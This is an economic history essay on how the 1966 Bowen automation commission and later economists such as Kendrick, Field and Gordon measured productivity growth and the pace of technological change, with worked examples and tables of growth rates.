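# How the 1966 Bowen commission measured the pace of technological change and productivity

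## The claim that automation had caused a leap in productivity, 1962–1965

In August 1964 the United States Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its first task was to assess the past effects of technological change and its "current and prospective role and pace". Many writers held that the computer had set off a second industrial revolution, and that machines would soon produce more than the country could use while employing fewer and fewer people. If so, the change should have shown up in the statistics for productivity, or output per hour of work. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that productivity had grown faster since the Second World War than before it, but that no "sharp break" in technical progress had occurred or was likely within ten years.

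Howard R. Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. Its thirteen other members included Robert Solow, an MIT economist who had tried in the 1950s to separate technical progress from the growth of capital; the sociologist Daniel Bell; and Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. Several members came from business, including John I. Snyder, a manufacturer of automated equipment. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM replaced Snyder in July 1965, after Snyder's death.

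### An indirect gauge

The commission saw no direct way to measure the rate of technological change, either by counting important innovations or by adding up their economic effects. Like most economists, it instead used output per man-hour, which is the volume of goods and services the economy produces in a year divided by the hours people work to produce them. A workshop that makes 1,000 chairs in 500 hours one year and 1,030 chairs in 500 hours the next has raised its output per man-hour by 3 percent. For a whole economy, statisticians value output at constant prices so that inflation does not count as growth. Most of the argument concerned the private economy, which includes farming but excludes government, because nobody had a satisfactory measure of what much of government produces.

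New machines raise this ratio, and so do many other things. The commission named the education, skill and health of workers and managers, and the plant and equipment at their disposal. The standard handbook on the figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Trends in Output per Man-Hour in the Private Economy, 1909-1958* (1959), added the layout of factories, the quality of management, labor relations, and how fully firms use their capacity. People also change sectors. An hour of factory work yields more value than an hour of farm work, so a laborer who leaves a farm for a factory raises the national average even if farm and factory both go on exactly as before. (Total factor productivity, a later refinement, divides output by labor and capital combined, which deals with some of these difficulties.)

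Productivity growth also varies with the business cycle. In a recession, firms lose sales faster than they cut staff, and their machines stand partly idle. When orders return, the same staff and machines produce more. Between 1947 and 1958, the Bureau found yearly productivity gains ranging from almost zero to nearly 8 percent. The largest came in 1950, a year of rapid expansion, and smaller ones came in the downturns of 1949, 1954 and 1958. The Bureau warned that one or two years of large gains did not mean that more would follow.

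A rise in output per man-hour cannot prove that technological change has sped up, because other factors also affect the figure. The commission instead reasoned that a change in technology large enough to have major effects on the economy would most likely show up in output per man-hour.

Economists had two ways of turning a run of yearly figures into a single growth rate. The compound rate uses only the first year and the last:

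compound rate = (Y_T / Y_0)^(1/T) − 1

Here Y_0 is output per man-hour in the first year, Y_T is its value in the last, and T is the number of years between them. The trend rate uses every year. One fits a straight line, ln Y_t = a + b·t, to the logarithms of the yearly values by least squares, and the slope gives the rate:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(ln Y_t − m) / Σ(t − t̄)²

trend rate = e^b − 1

where t̄ is the average of the year numbers and m the average of the logarithms. If the first year happens to be poor or the last one happens to be good, the compound rate takes in the whole of the accident and the trend rate only part of it. The economist John Kendrick (1973), in *National Productivity Trends*, worked out both for 1948–66 and got 3.4 percent by the compound formula and 3.24 percent by the fitted line. That may look like a quibble. But the whole dispute of the 1960s turned on whether growth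 was nearer 3 percent or 3.6, and the choice of method could account for a good part of such a gap.

### The case for a leap

Reported productivity growth was unusually high during the recovery from the recession of 1960–61. *Time* reported in 1963 that output per man-hour in manufacturing had risen more than 4 percent in each of the previous two years, compared with 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1962. It added that the Department of Commerce put the gain for 1963 at 4.3 percent, and it found the last comparable run in the 1920s. Reuther wanted wages to rise at least as fast as productivity.

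In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that presented such figures as the sign of a new era. Its signatories included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and the socialist writer Michael Harrington. They used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, which they expected to give "almost unlimited productive capacity" with less and less human labor. They wrote that an upsurge in productivity had first become visible in the statistics in 1960. They added that output per man-hour had risen by an average of more than 3.5 percent a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, well above both the long-run and postwar rates, and they expected it to rise faster still "from now on".

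The White House answered in April that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower included the July hearing on the bills in its *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

Harrington (1965), in *The Statues of Daedalus*, a chapter of his book *The Accidental Century*, argued that productivity growth had sped up. By his figures, output per man-hour had grown by 2.4 percent a year over the whole of 1909–62, but by 2 percent in 1909–47, 3.1 percent in 1958–63 and 3.6 percent in 1960–63. He thought industry had broken through a technological barrier in the mid-fifties. As examples, he wrote that ten men in 1964 could make as many automobile engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954, and that fourteen machine operators produced nine-tenths of the country's glass bulbs.

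Nobody seriously disputed the recent growth figures, but it is less clear what they meant. Harrington's series goes from 1909–47 straight to 1958–63, omitting the eleven years between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already published a trend rate of 3.1 percent for 1947–58, the same as Harrington's figure for 1958–63. On these numbers, the rate rose from 2 percent to about 3 around the end of the war, well before the breakthrough he described. The president's Council of Economic Advisers (1962) had also found, in *Economic Growth*, that national output per man-hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1947 to 1954 but by only 2.4 percent from 1954 to 1960. Any breakthrough in the mid-fifties would therefore have come while productivity growth was slowing.

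The case rests mainly on the 3.6 percent rate after 1960, which covers only three years. Anyone with the Bureau's yearly indexes could have found faster growth in earlier three-year periods. By the compound formula, output per man-hour grew 4.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1950 and 3.9 percent a year from 1949 to 1952, before many computers had reached industry.

### Bell's reply

Bell was already a member of the commission when *The New York Review of Books* published his essay "The Bogey of Automation" in August 1965. He argued that no one could prove the memorandum's claim that technological change was accelerating, because there was no agreed definition of technological change. If technology meant machinery, one might try adding up the money value of the nation's equipment, but the price of a bulldozer can rise just because a few makers dominate the market. Others pointed to the shrinking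 interval between an invention and its use in industry, with the transistor as their favorite example. Bell answered with atomic energy, which forecasters in 1946 had expected to transform the power supply but which was barely competitive with coal almost twenty years later.

Bell granted that output per man-hour was a gross measure that did not separate the effect of new machines from that of better-trained workers or a speed-up on the line, but it was the only consistent measure available. By that measure, the private economy had gained 2 percent a year in 1909–47 and 3 percent since the war. The most spectacular part of the increase came from farming, which gained 5.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1959, while manufacturing, where one would look first for automation, gained 2.5 percent. Bell saw "some slow upward movement" and attributed it to a healthier and better-educated labor force and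 to new methods of organization as well as new technology.

The Bureau's figures support Bell's point about farming. When the Bureau held the division of man-hours between farms and the rest of the economy constant, productivity growth in the whole private economy in 1947–58 fell from 3.1 percent a year to 2.6 or 2.7, so a noticeable part of the postwar gain came from people changing sectors. Bell's explanation of the farm figure is weaker. He attributed it to surplus workers leaving the land for better-paid factory jobs, whereas the Bureau credited machinery, insecticides, fertilizer and seed. Those are also technology, though not the kind the Triple Revolution committee had in mind. Bell's figure of 2.5 percent for manufacturing is also somewhat low, since the Bureau's rate for 1947–57 was 2.9.

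Two critics raised a more serious objection, that Bell had answered a claim about the last few years with averages over eighteen years, which would hardly show a speed-up that began in 1960. Leon Keyserling, who had headed the Council of Economic Advisers under President Truman, agreed with most of the essay, but in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that November he argued that the higher rates of the most recent years mattered more than long averages and were likely to persist or increase. Donald Michael, whose 1962 pamphlet had popularized the word cybernation, replied in the same issue that averages inherently hide the first effects of a new technique. He also quoted Solomon Fabricant, a leading authority on productivity statistics, as saying that the result depends on which five-year period one picks. In reply, Bell also quoted Fabricant, who found "no acceleration, no revolutionary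 change" in the productivity index, only growth of about 2.5 percent, close to the long-term rate.

Michael's objection has some merit, but it conflicts with the memorandum's use of the national figures as evidence for cybernation. If the effects of cybernation were still too small to move those figures, the figures could not be evidence for it. Keyserling's version is harder to dismiss. Answering it required a way to tell a new trend from an ordinary recovery.

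### What a recovery does to a short average

The Council of Economic Advisers had a practical reason to study productivity growth, because its "guideposts" for wages and prices depended on it. The guideposts, published since 1962, asked unions and employers to let hourly pay rise no faster than the national trend in output per man-hour. If both grow at the same rate, the labor cost of each unit of output stays level and firms have no cost reason to raise prices. The Council's 1964 report gave 3.2 percent as the latest figure for trend productivity, and that number became the guidepost. It was the average annual gain over the latest five years.

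By January 1966 the same calculation gave 3.6 percent. In *Prospects for Cost-Price Stability*, a chapter of its 1966 report, the Council declined to use the new figure. It explained that the earlier five-year average had worked because the period included both a recession year with an extraordinarily low gain, 1960, and a recovery year with an extraordinarily high one, 1962. The two roughly cancelled out. Now 1960 had dropped out of the period, while the recovery and four further years of fuller use of plant and labor remained.

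An invented series shows how much this can matter. Suppose the underlying trend is 3 percent growth every year, with no change in the pace of technology. Output per man-hour stays flat during a recession in year 1, then climbs back to its old path over the next four years.

| Year | Underlying trend | Actual level | Gain on the year before | Average gain, latest five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
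| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | | |
| 1 (recession) | 103.0 | 100.0 | 0.0% | |
| 2 | 106.1 | 105.0 | 5.0% | |
| 3 | 109.3 | 108.9 | 3.7% | |
| 4 | 112.6 | 112.4 | 3.2% | |
| 5 | 115.9 | 115.9 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 119.4 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 7 | 123.0 | 123.0 | 3.0% | 3.2% |

In year 5 the average, a compound rate, still includes the recession and is correct. In year 6 it jumps to 3.6 percent, although growth that year was ordinary, only because the recession year has dropped out of the averaging period. It then falls back. Fitting a trend line helps little over so short a period, since the line through years 1 to 6 still rises by 3.5 percent a year. A longer period or an explicit correction for the business cycle would fix the problem.

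The Council tried both. The plain average for 1947–65 was 3.3 percent, though the Council thought the immediate postwar years might have inflated it. Several statistical adjustments for short-run factors put the trend in the private economy between 3.0 and 3.3 percent, and the Council settled on "slightly over 3 percent". There was also direct evidence of the slack. Manufacturers were running at 77 percent of capacity when the expansion began in 1961 and at 89 percent by the end of 1965, close to the 92 percent they preferred. Productivity gains shrank as the slack did, and the preliminary figure for 1965 was 2.8 percent, in a year of strong growth. That is roughly what one would expect at the end of a recovery, but surprising if automation was speeding up productivity growth. However, the Bureau had warned against reading too much into any single year.

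The Council had a stake in the estimate. A trend of 3.6 percent would have entitled unions to larger raises just as the economy neared full employment, and the Council openly listed fighting inflation among its reasons for keeping the guidepost at 3.2 percent. It also published its range of estimates without showing how it had calculated them. Still, anyone could check the arithmetic behind the argument about the dropped recession year, and Kendrick's later trend rate of 3.24 percent for 1948–66 falls within the Council's range.

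Correcting for the business cycle invalidates the figure on which the Triple Revolution committee relied most. The committee dated the upsurge in productivity from 1960, a recession year, and measured it over the three years of recovery that followed. Even after the correction, productivity grew faster after the war than in the first half of the century, though this acceleration was more gradual. The Council's average growth rate for 1919–65 was only 2½ percent, but it suspected that this average, which included the Depression, seriously understated what the postwar economy could sustain.

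## What the commission measured in its February 1966 report

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its findings a month after the Council of Economic Advisers declined to raise the guidepost. The first chapter, "The Pace of Technological Change", is seven pages long, and signed comments by members fill most of the last two. In it the commission rejected both the view that the United States was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete and the opposite view that technology raised no serious social or economic problems.

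The members agreed that technical progress was rapid, and they credited research spending, longer education, city growth and better communications. They thought nobody could tell whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more "revolutionary" than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology had been. They concluded that technology had been changing faster in recent decades and might speed up further, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred ...". They did not specify how large a jump would have counted as a sharp break. Their evidence was growth rates for output per man-hour and two studies of how long new inventions take to come into use.

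### Growth before and after the war

Output per man-hour in the private economy grew at a trend rate of 2 percent a year over the 35 years that ended with the Second World War. Between 1947 and 1965 it grew at about 3.2 percent. These are all the rates that the commission gave, including a few from its second chapter, on unemployment:

| Output per man-hour, percent a year | 35 years before the war's end | Postwar (to 1965) |
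|---|---|---|
| Private economy | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Private nonfarm economy | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Manufacturing | not given | 2.6 |
| Farming | not given | 5.7 |
| Whole economy, government included | not given | 2.8 |

The commission attributed the low figure for the whole economy to "purely statistical reasons". The national accounts made no allowance for productivity gains in government, so including government employees pulled the average down. Kendrick later objected to this practice, citing a pilot study of five federal agencies in which productivity had risen markedly in two and slightly in the other three.

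The commission converted these rates into doubling times. It calculated that output per man-hour doubles in 36 years at 2 percent a year (35 is more exact), 28 years at 2.5 percent and about 24 years at 3 percent. At the commission's own 3.2 percent, it would double in 22 years. The members called the increase substantial, though they did not think it amounted to a technological revolution. The commission reasoned that if the product of an hour's work could double in little more than half a working lifetime, people had good reason to feel that everything was changing. In its view, the popular impression of rapid change was correct, and steady growth at 3 percent was enough to explain it.

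Another figure in the report seems at first to contradict the 3.2 percent. In the chapter on unemployment, the commission wrote that an industry keeping pace with the private economy would have raised its productivity by 81.2 percent between 1947 and 1965. Over 18 years that is a compound rate of

1.812^(1/18) − 1 = 0.034

or about 3.4 percent a year, close to the Council's plain average of 3.3. Growth at 3.2 percent would have added up to only 76 percent.

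Both figures can be right, because a compound rate depends on its end years. Output per man-hour was low in 1947, at 96.7 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics index (1947–49 = 100), and had reached 110.4 by 1950. The last year, 1965, came after a long recovery. A line fitted to the whole period would therefore start somewhat above the actual 1947 value, end somewhat below the actual 1965 value, or both. Kendrick found this pattern in his own series for 1948–66, where output was below the fitted line in the first year and above it in the last. The commission used trend rates for the periods before and after the war, so its comparison was at least consistent.

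The commission's single trend rate for 1947–65 is a poor guide to growth at the end of that period, which weakens the chapter as a reply to the Triple Revolution committee. The committee had claimed that productivity growth jumped after 1960. The commission's figure of 3.2 percent a year does not rule this out, because a line fitted to the whole period would give the same figure if growth had run at 3.1 percent until 1960 and 3.6 percent for the next five years. The Council's argument about recession and recovery was the better answer, but the commission did not repeat it in its chapter on pace.

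### Why farming matters so much

Without farming, the rise in the growth rate shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to half a point. The commission explained in a footnote that it only wanted to isolate the trend in "industry", not to suggest that farm productivity was unimportant. Farming was a small part of the economy, so it may seem odd that leaving it out makes such a difference.

Farm output per man-hour rose by 5.7 percent a year after the war, while farm output rose by only 1.4 percent, so farms needed fewer people. The number of farm owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left moved into work with higher output per hour, which raised the national average further.

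An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Over 18 years, farms' share of a country's working hours falls from 18 percent to 8 percent. An hour of farm work at first produces half as much as an hour of other work, but productivity grows by 5.7 percent a year on farms and 2.5 percent elsewhere.

| | Start | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Farm hours | 18 | 8 |
| Farm output per hour | 0.50 | 1.36 |
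| Farm output | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Nonfarm hours | 82 | 92 |
| Nonfarm output per hour | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Nonfarm output | 82.0 | 143.5 |
| Total output from 100 hours | 91.0 | 154.3 |

Total output per hour grows by about 3.0 percent a year, half a point more than in the nonfarm sector, where people do most of the work. Part of the extra growth comes from progress on farms and part from people leaving them. If farms had accounted for 18 percent of hours throughout, the total would have grown by 2.9 percent a year. If they had accounted for 8 percent throughout, it would have grown by 2.7 percent. The shift away from farm work therefore adds between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points a year, depending on which share is held fixed.

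The real gap between farm and nonfarm output per hour was wider than in the example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that in 1947 an hour of farm work produced 76 cents' worth of output and an hour of other private work $2.41, both in 1954 prices. Farms accounted for 22.3 billion of the private economy's 122.9 billion hours. With the real gap, the total in the example still grows by 3.0 percent, but the move off the land accounts for three or four tenths of a point, close to the four or five tenths that the Bureau had found for 1947–58. The example's growth rate is slightly below the commission's 3.2 percent, though rounding in the published rates could explain some of the difference.

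The effect of workers leaving farms is easier to see over a longer period. The Bureau estimated that from 1909 to 1958, productivity grew 2.1 percent a year on farms and 2.0 percent in the rest of the private economy, but 2.3 percent in the two combined. The combined rate was higher because workers moved from farms to other work.

Manufacturing productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year after the war, hardly faster than in the nonfarm economy as a whole, although the prophets of cybernation expected its effects in factories and offices. The Bureau found that manufacturing output per man-hour rose by about 3.7 percent a year in 1947–57 when only production workers' hours were counted. Its figure for everyone employed in manufacturing was lower, at 2.9 percent, because the number of nonproduction workers was growing faster. Harrington's example of ten men doing the work of 400 in making engine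 blocks may well have been real, but it leaves out the people the company hired elsewhere.

### From discovery to use

The commission also asked whether inventions were reaching the market faster. This is closer to what people usually mean by the pace of technology, and it avoids the problem of farm migration. The commission relied on two studies that experts prepared for it.

Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations whose commercial development had begun between 1885 and 1950. He divided the history of each one into two stages. The incubation period began with the basic discovery and the proof that the thing was technically feasible, and it ended when someone recognized its commercial potential and put up money to develop it. Commercial development then lasted until the product or process came on the market. The averages, in years, were:

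| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total fell by 23 years, and 21 of those came from shorter incubation. Once a firm or agency had decided to develop a discovery, the work took almost as long as before. More than half of the fall had happened by the interwar period, before commercial computers existed. Lynn found a similar pattern in how quickly innovations spread after their introduction. They spread considerably faster between the wars than early in the century, but only slightly faster again after 1945.

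The commission considered these results "quite consistent" with the productivity figures, but shorter delays between discovery and market can raise productivity growth only for a while unless the number or value of discoveries rises too. If a country makes ten useful discoveries a year, ten new products arrive every year whether each takes 37 years or 14 to reach the market. More than ten arrive in a year only while the delay is shrinking.

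The twenty cases are also split among three periods, with fewer than seven per period on average, so one slow invention could change the result noticeably. Adding a single case of 32 years to six that average 14 would raise their average to nearly 17. The mix of cases may also matter. Lynn's innovations took 19 years in total when the federal government paid for development and 31 when private industry did, and consumer products took 20 years against 34 for industrial ones. If the postwar group contained more government projects, its average would have fallen even if no type of innovation had sped up. The commission's table does not show the mix of cases in each period.

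A subtler problem is that slow inventions may not have reached the market when a researcher measures the delay. Suppose half of all discoveries always take 10 years to reach the market and the other half always take 30. In 1964, all the quick discoveries from 1945–54 are on the market but none of the slow ones are, so a researcher calculates an average delay of 10 years. For discoveries from the 1920s, the researcher gets the true average of 20 years. The delay seems to have halved, although it has not changed.

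The size of this bias in Lynn's figures depends on how he assigned innovations to periods. It could be severe if he used the date of discovery, but would be milder if he used the date when commercial development began, because a discovery that had waited decades could still enter the postwar group. Even then, a growing number of discoveries would fill the latest group with quick successes, because slower discoveries from the same years would not yet have entered commercial development.

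A sharp fall like Lynn's can come from the way the cases are sorted, as a later study shows. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, reported a study by the research institute Battelle of nine innovations, which had taken 18 years on average from first conception to first realization. Battelle saw no sign that the period was getting shorter. The five innovations completed between 1947 and 1959 averaged 16 years, and the three completed since 1960 averaged 19. But if the same nine are sorted by year of conception, the time seems to fall, from 22 years for the six conceived between 1908 and 1937 to 10 years for the three conceived in 1950 and 1951. The heart pacemaker, which took 32 years, counts as recent by the first method and old by the second. Nine cases prove little about the trend, and Klein, a licensing director at the chemical company Monsanto, was arguing for long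 patents.

The economist Edwin Mansfield looked mainly at how innovations spread after they appear. He took 12 innovations in four industries, including the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and the high-speed bottle filler, and traced the share of major firms that had adopted each one over the years. On average, about 14 years passed between invention and first commercial use. It then took 1 to 15 more years for half the firms in the industry to adopt the innovation. According to the commission's summary, Mansfield found only a "slight and unclear" tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past.

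Twelve cases over almost seventy years are too few to detect a modest change. Unfinished cases could distort this study too, since a recent innovation that was spreading slowly might not yet have reached half the firms. But that bias would make diffusion appear to have sped up, and Mansfield found hardly any speed-up, so his result is somewhat more convincing than Lynn's. The National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy* (1987) stated the result more strongly, citing Mansfield's 1966 work as finding little or no support for faster diffusion after the war. It also noted that the United States did not systematically collect figures on how fast particular technologies spread, which helps explain why the commission had to rely on case studies.

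Neither study offered much evidence about cybernation. Mansfield's adoption curves stopped in 1958 and none of his 12 innovations was a computer, while Lynn's sample left out anything whose commercial development began after 1950. The commission admitted that a few case studies could not be conclusive, but it saw evidence of faster development. It was more confident that the process remained slow. A major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use and perhaps another 5 to have a large effect on the economy, which gave the commission some grounds for looking ten years ahead.

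### "More than 50 percent"

Three union leaders on the commission, Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, added a comment to the chapter. Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, a former assistant secretary of defense, and the civil rights leader Whitney Young joined them. The five supported the report on the whole and did not dispute the sentence about a sharp break, but they felt that a "tone of urgency" was missing. They pointed to a "more than 50 percent increase" in the trend rate of productivity growth since the prewar period, which sounds far more dramatic than anything in the text above their comment.

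The five had used the same data but had taken the rates for the whole private economy, where growth went from 2 percent to 3.2 percent, a rise of 60 percent. Without farming, growth went from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, a rise of 25 percent. The commission printed both pairs of rates in the same paragraph, so a reader could get either impression.

The right pair to use depends on the question. The union leaders were worried about finding work and adequate incomes for everyone, and the total is the better measure for that, because a farmhand displaced by a mechanical cottonpicker needs a new job as much as a displaced machinist does. The total is misleading as a measure of whether automation had transformed industry, since much of its acceleration came from farms and from people leaving them. The 25 percent is more informative on that question, though it too reflects much besides automation.

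Philip Sporn of the American Electric Power Company, joined by Patrick Haggerty, complained from the other side that the commission had said too little about the benefits of technology. Sporn described automation as a "logical extension" of 200 years of technical progress and denied that it was a radical departure from past experience. The economist Wassily Leontief, who reviewed the report for The New York Review of Books that December, took the signed comments as proof that the consensus had covered up serious reservations. But neither comment offered alternative figures for the pace of change.

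Both percentages also use the prewar rate of 2 percent as their baseline. The commission noted that those 35 years included the Depression. If 2 percent understates normal growth, the 60 percent and 25 percent figures are both too high.

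## Later estimates of when productivity growth sped up

Later figures for output per man-hour mostly remove the worry that the Depression made the commission's prewar baseline of 2 percent a year too low. Kendrick's series for the private economy, which he carried back to 1889, shows growth of 2.0 percent a year in 1889–1919, before the Depression, and 2.2 percent in 1919–48, which includes all of it. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) gives a rate of about 2.5 percent for 1929–41. If anything, the Depression years raised the baseline slightly. Kendrick's compound rate for 1948–66, 3.4 percent, is well above all of these.

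It is harder to say how much of the increase came from technology.

### Allowing for capital

An investment boom can speed up output per man-hour even if invention goes on as before. Total factor productivity allows for this by counting capital as well as labor. In growth rates,

total factor productivity growth = output growth − s × capital growth − (1 − s) × labor growth

where s is capital's share of income. Suppose a workshop makes 3 percent more chairs in the same hours, but has also added 5 percent to its stock of tools. If capital has a weight of one-fifth, roughly its weight in Kendrick's postwar figures, combined input has risen by 1 percent and total factor productivity by about 2. Economists often treat that remainder as a gauge of technical progress, though it also takes in economies of scale, fuller use of plant and any errors in the data.

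Kendrick weighted hours by the average pay in each industry, so a laborer who moves from a farm to a better-paid factory job counts as an increase in labor. Total factor productivity then excludes most of the gain from such moves. Kendrick's measure therefore nearly avoids the farm problem in the commission's figures. Postwar total factor productivity grew by 2.5 percent a year with farming included and 2.4 percent without it.

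His rates divide the growth of output per man-hour into three parts:

| Percent a year | 1889–1919 | 1919–48 | 1948–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| More capital per worker | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shifts to better-paid industries | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Output per man-hour | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Growth in output per man-hour rose by 1.2 percentage points after 1948. About 0.7 of that came from total factor productivity, 0.4 from capital per worker and 0.1 from shifts between industries, though rounding could move each figure by about a tenth of a point. Capital per worker grew by 1.1 percent a year before 1919, by only 0.3 percent in 1919–48, when depression and war held investment down, and by 2.5 percent after 1948. So roughly a third of the speed-up came from heavier investment. That third may include some of the effect of automation, since a firm that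 buys an automatic lathe also adds to its capital.

### A turning point around the First World War

Even the 0.7 points may partly result from the choice of periods. Kendrick fitted trend lines to the yearly figures for total factor productivity and found growth of 1.0 percent a year for 1889–1916 and 2.3 percent for both 1916–29 and 1936–66. The trend for 1948–66 alone was also 2.3 percent. After 1929, total factor productivity fell below that year's peak and did not pass it until 1935, after which it grew at the old rate from a slightly lower level. Setting the Depression aside, Kendrick concluded that growth had not accelerated further since the First World War.

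That conclusion depends on the fitted lines. By the compound formula, Kendrick's figures give 2.0 percent for 1916–29 and 2.5 percent for 1948–66, an acceleration of half a percentage point. But 1916–29 is a short period for either method, especially with a war and a severe recession near its start. A later table in Kendrick (1984), *U.S. Economic Policy and Productivity Growth*, shows no postwar acceleration, with growth of 1.7 percent for 1889–1919, 2.2 percent for 1919–48 and 2.0 percent for 1948–73. However, the table combines Kendrick's estimates up to 1948 with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures after that, and its last period includes some slower years after 1966.

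The economist Robert Gordon also puts the change early. Bakker and colleagues report estimates from his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, that total factor productivity grew by 0.46 percent a year in 1890–1920 and by 1.89 percent a year in 1920–70. Gordon credits a few clusters of "great inventions", including electricity and the internal combustion engine. But an average over fifty years cannot show whether growth was faster after the Second World War than before it.

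Kendrick's figures are more useful on the claim that productivity took off in 1960. He measured growth from one business-cycle peak to the next, which removes much of the distortion from recoveries (he treated 1966 as a peak, though officially it was not one):

| Percent a year | 1948–53 | 1953–57 | 1957–60 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Output per man-hour | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

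Output per man-hour grew more slowly in the early 1960s than in the early 1950s, even though productivity growth looks like it returned to its earlier pace. Kendrick attributed much of the rise in output per unit of capital after 1960 to fuller use of existing plant, so 2.8 percent probably overstates the underlying rate of productivity growth.

### The case for the 1930s

Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that total factor productivity grew faster in 1929–41 than in any comparable period. Kendrick's 1961 book had compared 1929 with 1937 and found growth of only 1.6 percent a year. But unemployment was 3.2 percent in 1929 and 14.3 percent in 1937, so the comparison ran from a boom to an incomplete recovery. Field ended his period in 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9 percent. With that end date, Kendrick's data show growth of 1.97 percent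 a year in 1919–29, 2.27 percent in 1929–41 and 1.51 percent in 1941–48.

Rearmament had begun by 1941, but Field calculated that only 2.5 percent of the military spending of 1941–45 came before the end of that year. He thought this was too little for lessons from war production to have spread through private industry.

A Hoover Institution review of Field's 2011 book gives a simple version of the argument. About as many people were working in 1941 as in 1929, with about as much capital, yet they produced 33 to 40 percent more. Over twelve years that is growth of 2.4 to 2.8 percent a year, and nearly all of it must come from total factor productivity because the inputs had hardly changed.

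The gains were also widespread. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, found that manufacturing supplied 83 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in the private nonfarm economy in 1919–29 but only 48 percent during the Depression. Productivity growth sped up in electric utilities and railroads. Manufacturers employed 10,918 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Field suggested that their work left a stock of unused techniques that businesses drew on in the 1950s and 1960s. That is plausible given the commission's estimate that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach the market. If he is right, some of the postwar growth that people credited to automation came from research done before the war.

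Bakker and colleagues agree that productivity growth in the 1930s was impressive but deny that the decade ranked first. Their main objection concerns schooling. Kendrick's pay weights account for workers moving from poorly paid industries to better-paid ones, but not for a clerk in 1940 usually having spent longer in school than a clerk in 1900. High schools enrolled 11 percent of those aged 14 to 17 in 1900 and 68 percent in 1938. Bakker and colleagues used census returns to estimate the education, age and sex of workers in each industry, and weighted each group by its pay in 1940. They estimated that the quality of labor improved by 0.8 percent a year in 1899–1941, compared with 0.3 percent in Kendrick's figures. For 1929–41 they also replaced the stock of capital with an estimate of the services it provided, which gives more weight to short-lived equipment.

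When measured inputs grow faster, less growth remains for total factor productivity. The estimate for 1929–41 falls from 2.27 to 1.86 percent a year, with 0.30 points of the reduction due to labor quality and 0.11 to capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses similar methods for the years after 1948, so Bakker and colleagues could set its rates beside their own:

| Total factor productivity, percent a year | Kendrick's 1961 data | Bakker and colleagues |
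|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1909–19 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1919–29 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1929–41 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1948–60 | | 2.0 (Bureau) |
| 1960–73 | | 2.2 (Bureau) |

Both columns have their largest jump around 1919. In the second, growth then rises by a few tenths of a point at a time, with no jump after the war. Kendrick's own revisions also cast doubt on Field's ranking, since the yearly series he published in 1973 gives 1.9 percent for 1929–41 and 2.3 percent for 1948–60.

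Unemployment is the other main point of dispute. Field later estimated that each percentage point of unemployment lowered total factor productivity by about 0.9 percent. Since unemployment was 9.9 percent in 1941 and 3.8 percent in 1948, he reasoned that full employment would have raised 1941 productivity by 5.6 percent, which adds almost half a percentage point a year to growth since 1929. Bakker and colleagues reject this correction because the 9.9 percent counts people on government relief work as unemployed, and without them the figure is about 6 percent. Hourly pay in manufacturing also rose by 10.6 percent in 1941, which suggests that little slack remained.

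They say that only a correction as large as Field's could put the 1930s back in first place, which seems slightly too strong. By their own figures, a smaller correction based on the lower unemployment rate would add 0.17 percentage points, and a newer official series for output would add 0.23. Together these would bring 1929–41 to 2.26 percent, just above the 2.21 percent for 1960–73. They reject the newer series because it relinks its prices every year and can drift when prices swing as violently as they did in the 1930s. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) still puts growth in the private nonfarm economy in 1929–41 at almost 3 percent a year, close to the 2.97 percent he obtained in 2013 with the newer series and his cyclical correction.

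Economists have a similar disagreement about old machines. Gordon assumed that firms kept buildings and equipment longer when they could not afford to replace them, which would mean that official figures understate the growth of capital in the 1930s and 1940s. According to Field, this adjustment alone moved Gordon's period of fastest growth from 1928–50 to 1950–64 in work published in 2000. Field objected that a worn-out machine gives less service, and Bakker and colleagues found no evidence that firms had delayed retirements as Gordon supposed. The economic historians Moses Abramovitz and Paul David corrected in the other direction, arguing that newer equipment contains improvements that the statistics miss. Total factor productivity grew faster in 1948–66 than in 1929–48 before their correction, but more slowly after it.

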